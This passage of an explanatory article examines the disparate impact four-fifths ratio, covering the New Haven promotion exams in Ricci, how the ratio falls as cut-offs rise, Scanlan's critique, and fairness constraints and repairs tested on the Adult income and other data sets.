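| Lieutenant: white | 43 | 25 (58.1%) | | 10 (23.3%) | |
| Lieutenant: Black | 19 | 6 (31.6%) | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
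| Lieutenant: Hispanic | 15 | 3 (20%) | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

At the pass mark, every ratio is well below four-fifths. At the higher cut-off, three of the four ratios fall to zero. On the lieutenant exam, the best Black candidate came 13th and the best Hispanic candidate came 26th, so the top twelve were all white. An intermediate cut-off that just included the 13th candidate would have selected 5.3% of Black candidates (1 of 19) and 27.9% of white candidates (12 of 43), a ratio of 0.19. The ratio was 0.54 at the pass mark, which 34 people reached, and would have been 1 if everyone had passed.

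The Hispanic candidates for captain are an exception, since their ratio rises from 0.59 to 0.89. But only two of them were in contention, and if one had changed places with a white candidate, the ratio would have been 0.39. The other captain figures are also uncertain. By Fisher's exact test, a standard significance test for small samples, a difference as large as the one between Black and white pass rates for captain would arise by chance about 24% of the time.

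### The weighting and the Court's decision

The city's contract with the firefighters' union fixed the 60/40 weighting. The city later pointed to testimony that a 30/70 weighting, with the oral exam counting for more, would have put two Black candidates in contention for lieutenant and one for captain. If the other eight in contention for lieutenant had been white, the ratio for Black candidates would have been 0.57 instead of 0. Unlike moving the cut-off, reweighting changes the scores themselves and so can change the order of the candidates.

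The Supreme Court split five to four. The majority saw no evidence that the 60/40 weighting was arbitrary or that 30/70 would identify qualified candidates equally well. Because the weighting came from collective bargaining, the majority presumed it had a rational reason. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that a rational bargain can still produce a poor test. She cited a 1996 survey in which cities that used written exams gave them a median weight of 30%, and testimony that nearby Bridgeport had seen less skewed results after giving priority to its oral exam. The dissent is more persuasive on the origin of the weighting, since a union contract is weak evidence about who will make a good officer. But the city had no study showing that 30/70 would have been better for New Haven.

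The city also raised "banding", its earlier practice of rounding scores to whole numbers and treating candidates with the same rounded score as tied. Banding would have put four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate in contention for the vacancies. The majority held that adopting banding after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would violate the ban on adjusting scores by race.

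New Haven's Civil Service Board had split two to two on whether to certify the results, so the city promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, sued. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was intentional discrimination, because the city had acted on the race of the high scorers. To justify discarding them, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

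Besides the low ratios, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The majority found no strong evidence of either. The company that wrote the exams had interviewed officers, accompanied them on duty and based its questions on material that the department had approved. The dissenters would have required only good cause to doubt the exams, and they thought the city had it, partly because written tests are poor at measuring leadership. They objected that the majority's standard nearly required an employer to prove its own violation.

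Under the ruling, an employer may consider how a test will affect each group while designing it, but once the results are in, the employer needs strong evidence before it can discard them because of race.

### Why the ratio falls as the cut-off rises

New Haven had too few candidates to show a smooth relationship between cut-off and ratio, but a simple model can. Suppose that scores in group A follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that scores in group B follow the same curve moved down by half a standard deviation. (The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. About two thirds of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean.) Let $t$ be the cut-off, measured in standard deviations from group A's mean. The selection rates are

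$$r_A(t) = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad r_B(t) = 1 - \Phi(t + 0.5),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution below the point $x$ standard deviations above its mean.

| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 points | 0.82 | 1.94 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 points | 0.62 | 1.38 |
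| +1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 9.2 points | 0.42 | 1.11 |
| +2 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 points | 0.27 | 1.02 |

The groups and the test are the same in every row, but the disparate impact ratio falls from 0.82, which meets the four-fifths threshold, to 0.27. Meanwhile the ratio of rejection rates moves towards 1.

The ratio falls because group B loses its selected members faster than group A as the cut-off rises. A group's hazard rate measures this speed: it is the proportion of those still selected who would drop out, per unit of a very small rise in the cut-off. The term comes from the study of survival, where it means the death rate at a given age among people who are still alive. If $f_g(t)$ is the density of group $g$'s scores at the cut-off, the hazard rate is

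$$h_g(t) = \frac{f_g(t)}{r_g(t)}.$$

Now let $R(t) = r_B(t)/r_A(t)$ be the disparate impact ratio. As the cut-off rises, each selection rate falls at the speed $f_g(t)$. Differentiating the logarithm of the ratio gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln R(t) = -\frac{f_B(t)}{r_B(t)} + \frac{f_A(t)}{r_A(t)} = h_A(t) - h_B(t).$$

The ratio therefore falls exactly where group B's hazard rate is higher than group A's. At a cut-off of 0 in the model, the hazard rates are 0.80 for group A and 1.14 for group B. If the cut-off rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation, group A loses about 0.80% of its selected members and group B about 1.14%, so the ratio falls by about 0.34%. The hazard rate of a normal distribution rises steadily with the score. Group B's mean is half a standard deviation below group A's, so group B has the higher hazard rate at every cut-off, and the ratio always falls as the cut-off rises.

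A lower selection rate at every cut-off is not enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that 60% of group A and 30% of group B score at least 70, and that 50% of group A and 30% of group B score at least 75. Raising the cut-off from 70 to 75 excludes more people from group A but none from group B, so the ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017), in *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX*, prove that a stronger condition is sufficient. If $f_B(s)/f_A(s)$ never rises with the score $s$, so that group B is relatively rarer at higher scores, then both the selection ratio and the rejection ratio fall, or at least never rise, as the cut-off rises. For the selection ratio, the hazard rates provide a short proof. Under the condition, every score $s$ above the cut-off satisfies

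$$\frac{f_B(s)}{f_B(t)} \leq \frac{f_A(s)}{f_A(t)}.$$

Adding up over all scores from $t$ upwards gives $r_B(t)/f_B(t) \leq r_A(t)/f_A(t)$, which is the same as $h_B(t) \geq h_A(t)$.

Two normal distributions satisfy this condition at every score only if they have the same spread. If group B's standard deviation in the model were 1.2 instead of 1, the ratios at the four cut-offs would be 0.79, 0.68, 0.67 and 0.82. At a cut-off of +3 the ratio would be 1.31, because the group with the wider spread has a larger share of its members at both extremes. Thomas and Hettmansperger warn that even a small difference in spread can make the pattern fail at some cut-off.

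With real scores, the ratio often falls as the cut-off rises over the range that matters. Thomas and Hettmansperger model reading scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, with a mean of 531 for white test-takers and 429 for African Americans, and standard deviations of 100 and 103. The ratio is 0.68 at a cut-off of 400, 0.28 at 550 and 0.20 at 600. They caution that the applicants to any one college may look very different, since people tend to apply where they have a reasonable chance of admission.

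### Raising the ratio by selecting more people

A disparate impact ratio thus describes a score at a particular cut-off. In the model, an employer using the same test could meet the four-fifths threshold by selecting at least 81% of group A and therefore at least 65% of group B.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the gap in mean scores in New Haven. If captain scores were normal with the same spread in each group, pass rates of 64% for white candidates and 37.5% for Black candidates would put the means 0.68 standard deviations apart. The lieutenant pass rates of 58.1% and 31.6% also give 0.68. On this estimate, the lieutenant exam has a lower ratio than the captain exam (0.54 compared with 0.59) only because it was harder to pass.

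To reach a ratio of 0.8 with this difference in scores, the city would have had to pass about 89% of white candidates and 72% of Black ones. But lowering the pass mark would not have changed who ranked in the top nine or ten, so no Black candidates would have been in contention for the vacancies.

An employer with a fixed number of jobs can't select more people, so a more lenient pass mark only shifts the choice to the next stage. If the employer draws lots among those who passed, the expected ratio among the people promoted is the ratio at the pass mark. If it promotes from the top down, the ratio at the higher cut-off applies instead. That ratio is also less reliable when few people are selected. With 23.3% of white lieutenant candidates in contention, about 8% of Black candidates would be in contention under the model, or one or two of the 19, and the chance that none would be was about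 one in five.

### Scanlan's case against ratios

James Scanlan, a Washington lawyer, has written about this pattern since 1987 and believes it makes ratios misleading measures of disparity. Scanlan (2014), in *Brief of James P. Scanlan as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*, made this argument to the Supreme Court in a fair housing case. In the brief's example, two groups' average test scores are half a standard deviation apart. A high cut-off passes 80% of one group and 63% of the other, and a low cut-off passes 95% and 87%.

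| Measure | High cut-off | Low cut-off | Disparity at the low cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of pass rates, lower to higher | 0.79 | 0.92 | Smaller |
| Gap | 17 points | 8 points | Smaller |
| Ratio of failure rates, higher to lower | 1.85 | 2.60 | Larger |
| Odds ratio, higher to lower | 2.35 | 2.84 | Larger |

Lowering the cut-off reduces the disparity on two of the four measures and increases it on the other two. Scanlan concludes that none of the four can measure the strength of whatever makes the groups' outcomes differ, because a sound measure would stay the same when only the cut-off moves.

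Scanlan's main practical example is mortgage lending. Since at least 1994, US regulators had encouraged lenders to relax their standards, partly to help minority applicants, but they usually judged lenders by the ratio of rejection rates. Relaxing standards tends to make that ratio worse, so lenders who followed the advice increased their risk of being sued. Schield describes a similar result for the public schools of St. Paul, Minnesota, in *Statistical Literacy*. When the schools cut back on suspensions, the rates fell for both Black and white pupils, but Black pupils went from 6.2 to 7.6 times as likely as white pupils to be suspended.

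Employers could face the same problem. In the Federalist Society's *Is the Disparate Impact Doctrine Unconstitutionally Vague?*, Scanlan points out that the agencies' guidance allows a comparison of rejection rates when selection rates are too high for any group's rate to fall below four-fifths of the highest. In the normal model, group B's selection rate reaches 80% when group A's is 91%. The rejection rates are then 20% and 9%, a ratio of 2.2, and lowering the cut-off further raises this ratio. An employer that lowers its cut-off to satisfy the comparison of selection rates could therefore do worse on the comparison of rejection rates.

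As an alternative, Scanlan proposes the probit method, which uses the two selection rates to estimate the distance between the groups' means in standard deviations. It gave 0.68 for both New Haven exams. Scanlan acknowledges that the method assumes normal distributions and becomes unreliable when an earlier stage has removed part of the population. New Haven's captain exam has this problem, because only people who had served as lieutenants could take it. The method also gives no finite answer when one group's selection rate is zero, as it was for Black candidates at the higher cut-off.

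Schield agrees that the search for a better measure is worthwhile but sees no reason to assume that real scores fit the probit model, and suggests it may be best to go back to the gap in percentage points. But the gap also depends on the cut-off. In the normal model, it rises from 15 points to 19 and then falls to 2.

The main reply to Scanlan is that people experience the decision made at the actual cut-off, not the distance between two averages. In the normal model, a member of group B is 82% as likely to be selected as a member of group A at a cut-off of −1, and 42% as likely at a cut-off of +1. This difference matters to applicants, even though the groups' scores are equally far apart in both cases.

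The cut-off can affect the size of the disparate impact even when a test alone decides the outcome, as a bar exam does for aspiring lawyers, so Scanlan goes too far in arguing that it seems to have no effect. *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) used actual and simulated pass marks to study the state's bar exam. Lowering the pass mark from 1440 to 1300 would have narrowed the gap between white and Black pass rates from 27.4 points to 14.5 and brought more minority lawyers into the profession. The study also found no evidence in disciplinary statistics that a high pass mark protected the public better.

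US courts have also focused on the cut-off in use. Scanlan acknowledges that, under *Connecticut v. Teal*, disparate impact is measured at the point where a standard limits who can go further. According to the Federalist Society's *The U.S. Department of Education and Two Court Decisions Probe the Limits*, an appeals court held in *Lanning v. SEPTA* that a discriminatory cut-off must measure the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. A U.S. District Court applied that standard to the cut-off scores the Delaware State Police used to screen applicants from 1992 to 1998. An employer whose test is relevant to the job may therefore still have to defend the score it requires.

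Scanlan's argument is much stronger against comparisons between employers with different selection rates. Suppose one employer hires 5% of group A and 3% of group B, a ratio of 0.60, and another hires 80% and 64%, a ratio of 0.80. The groups' means, estimated by the probit method, are 0.24 standard deviations apart at the first employer and 0.48 apart at the second, so the employer with the worse ratio has the smaller difference in scores. Comparing the employers requires the selection rates as well as the ratios, or a measure that doesn't require choosing a cut-off, such as the one in New York City's rules for hiring audits.

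## The Adult income data: enforcing the ratio when outcome rates differ

The Adult income data record whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, which is the outcome models are usually asked to predict. The New Haven exam results don't include how well each candidate would have done as an officer, so they can't be used to check whether a higher ratio would have meant worse promotions. The Adult data cover 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, limited to those over 16 who worked and had an income above $100. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* (1996), the page that distributes the data, lists 14 attributes, including age.

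The Adult data doesn't record hiring or other decisions about people, so researchers treat a prediction of high income as a favourable decision. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020), for example, uses it as a stand-in for approving a bank loan.

### Outcome base rates of 30% and 11%

The data cover 32,650 men and 16,192 women, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). According to the UCI codebook, 23.93% of all records are above the $50,000 line. Besse and colleagues find that women's outcome base rate is 0.36 times men's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.38. These figures give outcome base rates of 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women, which means about 9,920 men and 1,770 women are above the line. The difference of 19.45 percentage points matches the one in *FAHT* (2019), a paper on fair decision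 trees.

A perfect predictor would select exactly the people who earn more than $50,000. Its selection rates would be 30.4% and 10.9%, so its disparate impact ratio would be 0.36, less than half the four-fifths threshold.

Trained models tend to have even lower ratios. Besse and colleagues trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, and all four had a ratio by sex below 0.36. A model in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* had a ratio of 0.078. It selected 12.8% of the test records. If two thirds of the test records were men, as in the full data, it selected about 18% of men and 1.4% of women.

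The cut-off helps to explain these low ratios. A model normally predicts a high income only for people who are more likely than not to have one. Few people score that high, so the model can select a much smaller share than the 24% who have a high income. As in New Haven, stricter selection tends to lower the ratio. Besse and colleagues also found that the models missed high earners more often among women than among men.

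### The least error under a required ratio

Any rule that meets the four-fifths threshold on these data must make some wrong predictions. The minimum follows from a lemma in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019): a group's error rate is at least the absolute difference between its selection rate and its outcome base rate. If 11 people in a group of 100 have high incomes and a rule selects 24, at least 13 of the selections are wrong.

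Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the two groups' shares of the population, and suppose group B has the lower outcome base rate. A rule with selection rates $r_A$ and $r_B$ then has a total error of at least

$$w_A\,|r_A - p_A| + w_B\,|r_B - p_B|.$$

Now require a ratio of at least $t$, where $t$ is higher than $p_B/p_A$. The rule can select more of group B than have the outcome, or fewer of group A, or do some of each. (Moving either rate in the opposite direction would only add errors.) Let $x$ be the amount by which group A's selection rate falls below $p_A$. Group B's rate must then be at least $t(p_A - x)$, so the least total error is

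$$w_A x + w_B\big(t(p_A - x) - p_B\big) = w_B(t p_A - p_B) + (w_A - t w_B)\,x.$$

If $w_A$ is greater than $t w_B$, the error grows with $x$. The best choice is to leave group A alone and raise group B's rate. Otherwise it is best to leave group B alone and lower group A's rate to $p_B/t$. The least error is therefore

$$\begin{cases} w_B\,(t p_A - p_B) & \text{if } w_A > t w_B,\\[4pt] w_A\,(p_A - p_B/t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

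In the Adult data, women are group B and make up 33.2% of the records, so the first case applies. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the rule must select 24.3% of women, but only 10.9% have high incomes, so it must be wrong about at least 13.4% of women. That is about 2,170 people, or 4.4% of all records. Selecting fewer men instead would cause errors on 11.2% of all records, because there are more men and a larger share of their decisions would have to change. With a threshold of 0.8, lowering group A's rate causes fewer errors only when group B is more than 1.25 times as large as group A.

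Exact parity would require errors on at least 6.4% of the records. Zhao and Gordon prove that under exact parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their outcome base rates, regardless of the groups' sizes. Here that difference is 19.45 percentage points, so the error rate must be at least 9.7% for at least one of the two groups, men or women.

Only someone who already knew everybody's income could reach these minimums. An ordinary model makes many more mistakes, and the formula doesn't determine how many more it would make if the ratio were enforced. A low total error is also easy to reach on these data, because a rule that selects nobody classifies 76% of the records correctly, with a parity gap of zero.

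### Why calibration and the ratio conflict

A calibrated score averages 0.304 for men and 0.109 for women, by the counting argument of Kleinberg and colleagues. To bring the ratio of these averages to 0.8, someone would have to raise women's average score above the share of women with high incomes, or lower men's average score below the share of men with high incomes.

A similar conflict arises for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a prediction means the same thing for both groups: of the people selected, a share $v$ have the outcome, and of those rejected, a smaller share $u$ do. Each group's outcome base rate is then $p_g = u + r_g(v - u)$, so the group with the lower outcome base rate also has the lower selection rate, and

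$$\frac{p_B}{p_A} = \frac{u + r_B(v-u)}{u + r_A(v-u)} \geq \frac{r_B}{r_A}.$$

The inequality holds because adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 moves it closer to 1. So the disparate impact ratio can't exceed the ratio of the outcome base rates. On the Adult data, any prediction that means the same for men and women has a disparate impact ratio of at most 0.36.

Under the least-error rule for a ratio of 0.8, selection no longer means the same thing for men and women. Every man the rule selects has a high income, but only 45% of the women it selects do. A lender who relied on its decisions would learn that selection was weaker evidence of a high income for a woman, and might start to give it less weight.

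A calibrated score with many possible values can happen to produce a ratio of 0.8 at one cut-off. But at that cut-off, outcome rates must differ between the two groups among either the selected or the rejected members.

### From a low ratio to a guess about the group

Feldman and colleagues approached the problem without using outcome base rates. They imagined an employer, Alice, who makes decisions with a private algorithm that uses every attribute except group membership. An auditor, Bob, can see the applicants' data but not the algorithm. They reasoned that if Bob cannot infer applicants' groups from their other attributes, Alice's algorithm cannot treat the groups very differently.

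They measured Bob's success with the balanced error rate, the average of his error rates on the two groups. This keeps him from scoring well just because one group is larger. If 90% of applicants are men, always guessing "man" gives an ordinary error rate of 10% but a balanced error rate of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Their theorem connects this error to the four-fifths threshold. Suppose that a rule selects a share $b$ of the disadvantaged group B and a share $r_A$ of group A, and that its ratio $b/r_A$ is 0.8 or less. Bob can turn the rule into a guess about group membership by guessing A for everyone it selects and B for everyone it rejects. He is wrong about the members of A whom the rule rejects, a share $1 - r_A$, and about the members of B whom it selects, a share $b$. His balanced error rate is

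$$\frac{(1 - r_A) + b}{2}.$$

Since the ratio is at most 0.8, $r_A$ is at least $b/0.8 = 1.25b$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{(1 - r_A) + b}{2} \leq \frac{1 - 1.25b + b}{2} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{8}.$$

For example, if the rule selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the ratio is 0.60. Bob's guesses have a balanced error rate of 40%, below the limit of 46.25%.

Conversely, if Bob can guess people's group with a balanced error of at most $1/2 - b/8$, where $b$ is the share of group B that he mistakes for A, then selecting everyone he guesses to be in A gives a ratio of 0.8 or less. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) extends the theorem to any threshold $t$, for which the limit becomes $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{2}\left(\frac{1}{t} - 1\right)$.

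### The certificate and its limit

Bob can use the theorem to test the data without seeing Alice's algorithm. He trains a model to predict the group from the other attributes with as low a balanced error as he can. If that error is above $1/2 - b/8$, he certifies the data as free of disparate impact, because a rule with a ratio of 0.8 or less would have let him predict the group with lower error. Feldman and colleagues estimate $b$ from the data.

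The weakness is that $b$ describes one particular rule, and Alice's next rule may select a different share of group B. Suppose the least possible balanced error is 0.47. At $b = 0.4$ the limit is 0.45, so the data pass. But a rule that selects 10% of group B and 16% of group A has a balanced error of $(0.84 + 0.10)/2 = 0.47$, which is possible with these data, and its ratio is only 0.625. The certificate covers only rules that select more than 24% of group B, because $1/2 - b/8$ equals 0.47 at $b = 0.24$.

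The least balanced error, call it $\varepsilon$, really limits the parity gap. Turning any rule into a guess gives a balanced error of half of one minus the gap, so no rule can have a gap larger than $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which is 6 percentage points in the example. (Del Barrio and colleagues identify this maximum gap with the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.) The lowest possible ratio is then

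$$\frac{b}{b + 1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

If the groups' selection rates may differ by at most 6 percentage points, the disparate impact ratio can be as low as 0.87 when the rule selects 40% of group B, 0.63 when it selects 10%, and 0.25 when it selects 2%.

Feldman and colleagues recognised that their bound becomes uninformative as $b$ approaches zero. They warned that a company could exploit this by interviewing many members of the disadvantaged group without hiring them, which lowers the group's selection rate. The problem can also arise without bad faith, since an employer with few vacancies selects a small share of every group. The theorem therefore does not fully support their aim of certifying data against disparate impact from any algorithm, whatever outcome it predicts.

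Bob also needs a good model, because if his misses a pattern that Alice's algorithm finds, he will overestimate the least error and may certify data that he shouldn't. Feldman and colleagues are optimistic about this, since progress in machine learning helps the auditor as well as the employer. In their experiments, they compared the certificate with the ratios of three kinds of classifier on original and altered versions of three data sets. They wrongly certified only a few cases, all very close to the limit, and attributed these to errors in estimating $b$.

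### Repairing scores by rank

For data that fail the test, Feldman and colleagues proposed a repair that changes the attributes and leaves the recorded outcomes alone. It replaces each person's value with one that depends only on the person's rank within their own group. With two groups, the new value is halfway between the values that the groups have at that rank. If a person in group $g$ has the value $y$, and $F_g(y)$ is the share of the group at or below it, the repaired value is

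$$\bar{y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_A^{-1}(q) + F_B^{-1}(q)\right), \qquad q = F_g(y).$$

They illustrate this with invented scores on the SAT. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both receive 625. (The paper places them at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations up is nearer the 98th. At the 95th, a man with 482 and a woman with 714 would both receive 598.)

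The repair keeps everyone's order within their own group but can reverse the order between groups. A woman who scored 600, half a standard deviation above the women's mean, receives a repaired score of 512.5 and now ranks below the man who scored 500. Any cut-off on the repaired score selects the same top percentage of men and of women. Feldman and colleagues compare this with a Texas law that admitted the top tenth of every high school class to the state university, though that law grouped people by school instead of race.

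When the data have several attributes, they repair each one separately, so combinations of attributes can still indicate a person's group. Suppose that two yes-or-no attributes are each "yes" for half of both groups, but always agree in group A and always differ in group B. Neither attribute needs repair on its own, yet a rule that selects people whose two attributes agree would select all of group A and nobody from group B. Del Barrio and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting all the attributes together.

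Alice may want to sacrifice less accuracy than a full repair requires. In a partial repair of strength $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, each value moves only part of the way:

$$\bar{y}_\lambda = (1 - \lambda)\,y + \lambda\,\bar{y}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5. Feldman and colleagues call this the geometric repair. They also offer a combinatorial version, which moves people through the ranks of existing values but can change the order within a group.

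A partial repair can move scores most of the way and still leave the gap in selection rates unchanged. Del Barrio and colleagues construct an example with two groups whose scores don't overlap. In a version of it, everyone in group A scores between 60 and 61, and everyone in group B scores between 39 and 40. A 95% repair moves group A to between 50.025 and 51.025 and group B to between 48.975 and 49.975. A cut-off of 50 still selects all of group A and none of group B. They suggest repairing at random instead, giving each person the fully repaired score with probability $\lambda$ and the original score otherwise. The parity gap is then at most $1 - \lambda$, or 5 percentage points here. The example is extreme, since real scores usually overlap, but it shows that $\lambda$ alone is a poor guide to the ratio.

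The repair also adjusts scores by group, and the 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust scores by race or sex. For lenders, *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) concludes that neither method would be permitted, because lenders may not use a protected attribute in training or prediction. The paper adds that lenders may not introduce randomness into the input data. Feldman and colleagues saw this difficulty in *Ricci*.

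### The repair on three data sets

Feldman and colleagues tested their repair on the Adult data, German credit records and the New Haven exams. They measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the recorded outcome, so a coin toss would score 50%. All three data sets began with a ratio below 0.8, and the repair could raise each ratio above 0.8.

| Data | Comparison | Usefulness before repair | After full repair |
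|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Women and men | about 74% | about 72% |
| German credit | Younger and older, split at age 25 | about 72% | about 50% |

The small loss on the Adult data is measured against a model that had already lost some information. The repair works only on attributes with a natural order, so the researchers removed the others before they started. They also repaired for sex and race together, and the loss was close to the larger of the two separate losses.

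The repair removed all predictive power from the German credit data, which contain 1,000 people whom a bank classified as good or bad risks. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in the bank's decisions. That can't be the whole explanation, since the repair preserves each age group's ranking on every attribute and should leave some information about who is a good risk. The small size of the data set may have contributed. It also makes the ratio uncertain. When *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) compared applicants in the same data by origin, the ratio was not significantly below 0.8.

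For New Haven, the researchers treated everyone who passed as promoted and combined the Black and Hispanic candidates into one group. On the full exam results, the pass rates are 60% for white candidates and 30% for the combined group, a ratio of 0.50. The researchers used a pass on the original exam as the "correct" outcome, so any repair that changed who passed would count as a loss of usefulness, even if the candidates it selected would have made better officers.

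Feldman and colleagues also reported better accuracy than earlier methods at any given level of fairness. Part of that advantage came from their logistic regression, which was fairer and more accurate than the earlier baseline even before the repair, possibly because they had set it to give both outcomes equal weight.

### Simpler remedies on the Adult data

Besse and colleagues tried several familiar remedies on the Adult data. Leaving sex out of the model barely changed the ratio, because other attributes carry much of the same information. Training on equal numbers of men and women didn't help much either. Training a separate model for each sex raised the ratio only slightly toward the 0.36 in the data.

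They also examined a check that French courts accept as evidence of discrimination, which consists of changing a person's sex, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the decision changes. A model that gives each person the better of the two predictions always passes. The researchers built such a model, but its disparate impact ratio hardly improved. A man and a woman with the same other attributes now received the same prediction, but men and women still differed in those attributes.

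Only a different cut-off for women raised the ratio to about 0.8. The overall error rate rose modestly, but the number of women wrongly predicted to have high incomes clearly increased. This is expected from the least-error calculation, in which even a perfect predictor adjusted to a ratio of 0.8 would be wrong about 55% of the women it selected, while its overall error would be only 4.4%. The overall error rate hides the concentration of errors among the selected women because women are a third of the data and few of them have high incomes.

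### The choice of the $50,000 line

The accuracy lost by enforcing parity also depends on where the data's creators set the income threshold. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced the records to the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey and reconstructed a slightly larger set of 49,531 people with their exact incomes. The median income in 1994 was $26,000. The $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

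A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. Logistic regression classified 85% of all records correctly and 92.7% of women's records. Higher accuracy for women is unusual, since models often perform worse for disadvantaged groups. Someone who compared accuracy by sex might conclude that the model worked especially well for women.

Ding and colleagues varied the income cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000 and enforced parity in three ways: by adjusting the data, the training or the finished model's decisions. Enforcing parity reduced accuracy significantly more with the cut-off near $25,000 than near $50,000. This may be because, by the least-error formula, the minimum loss of accuracy under exact parity is proportional to the difference in outcome base rates, which tends to be largest near the middle of the income distribution. In the normal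 model used for New Haven, moving the cut-off from one standard deviation above group A's mean to the mean itself increases this difference from 9 percentage points to 19.

More than 300 papers on fairness had used the Adult data by 2021, so many published estimates of the accuracy lost by enforcing parity may be too low for other cut-offs. Ding and colleagues built replacements from newer census surveys, including an income task with 1.66 million people. The effect of the same method still varied greatly between US states, and a model trained in one state could become more or less fair when used in another.

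### Group-specific cut-offs in eight evaluations

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a broader test from September 2026, applied one tool to eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, income, lending, health care and education. The tool chooses a separate cut-off for each group, which is also the optimal form of rule under a parity constraint. Two of the evaluations used the same law school records, so the study had seven independent sources of data.

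The tool narrowed the parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where a model started with a gap above 20 points. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases that started below 5 points. Most of the failures among the 14 cases came from how the study measured the gap. It compared the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates, regardless of their size, and one data set had a group with a single member. When groups with fewer than 30 test records were removed, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. It also narrowed the gap in the remaining case when its cut-offs were set on records not used to train the model.

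The clearest success was in predicting which law students would pass the bar exam, where the ratio of minority to majority pass predictions rose from 0.64 to 0.96. The loss of accuracy varied widely. In the second evaluation on the same records, three models each reduced the parity gap by 96% to 97%, but they lost 1.0, 14.8 and 15.9 percentage points of accuracy. On criminal justice data and the newer census income data, the loss was at most 3.5 points.

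These losses combine the effects of two changes, the fairness constraint and a different way of choosing cut-offs. The original models used a standard cut-off, whereas the tool looked for cut-offs that gave both outcomes equal weight. When most people in the data have the same outcome, that change alone can reduce ordinary accuracy. The study did not test the fairness constraint separately, so its figures don't show how much accuracy is lost by enforcing parity alone.

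Consumer loans showed the same problem as the business loans described earlier, on a larger scale. One model predicted default 2.78 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. The tool reduced this ratio to 0.97, but predicted default rates rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, twice the actual rate. A lender who followed these predictions would have treated the lowest and highest income quarters about equally, but would have denied many low-income applicants loans they would otherwise have received.

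### Lost accuracy or corrected labels

All of these losses of accuracy are measured against the recorded outcomes. Feldman and colleagues observed that a loss of accuracy may be desirable if the original accuracy came from reproducing past discrimination. In that case, a prediction that contradicts the record may be right. The least-error formula would then give the number of records that a fair rule must contradict, and some or all of those records might be wrong.

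A hiring experiment illustrates the second reading. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of an earlier study that sent about 40,000 fictitious applications to US employers. The applicants varied in age but had comparable qualifications, so the difference in callback rates measures age discrimination. Employers called back 18.7% of the younger applicants and 14.0% of the middle-aged and older ones, a ratio of 0.75.

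A rule with exact parity would have to contradict at least 1.6% of the recorded decisions in these data. Young applicants make up only about a third of the total, so the second case of the formula applies, and the way to contradict the fewest decisions is to call back fewer young applicants. Because the employers' decisions were discriminatory, a fair rule should disagree with some of them, even though anyone who trusted the records would count this as a loss of accuracy.

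Equal callback rates in the training data are not enough to correct such decisions. Sariola and colleagues tested a common method that deletes rejected older applicants at random until both age groups have the same callback rate. They then compared false positive rates, meaning the share of people without a callback on record whom the model would call back. One model favoured older applicants by 3.1 percentage points when judged by the employers' decisions, but favoured younger ones by 4.2 points when judged by corrected decisions. A neural network favoured younger applicants by 9.5 points when judged by the corrected decisions. The deletion had equalised the callback rates but kept the individual decisions in which employers had preferred a younger applicant.

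To correct the decisions, the researchers estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chances, then reversed the decisions it had probably influenced most until callback rates were equal. Training on the corrected decisions reduced the first model's difference from 4.2 points to 1.7. This comparison favours their method, because they corrected the training data and the test data with the same procedure. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the applicants' true quality. Still, the study gives good reason to distrust a fairness test that treats biased decisions as correct.

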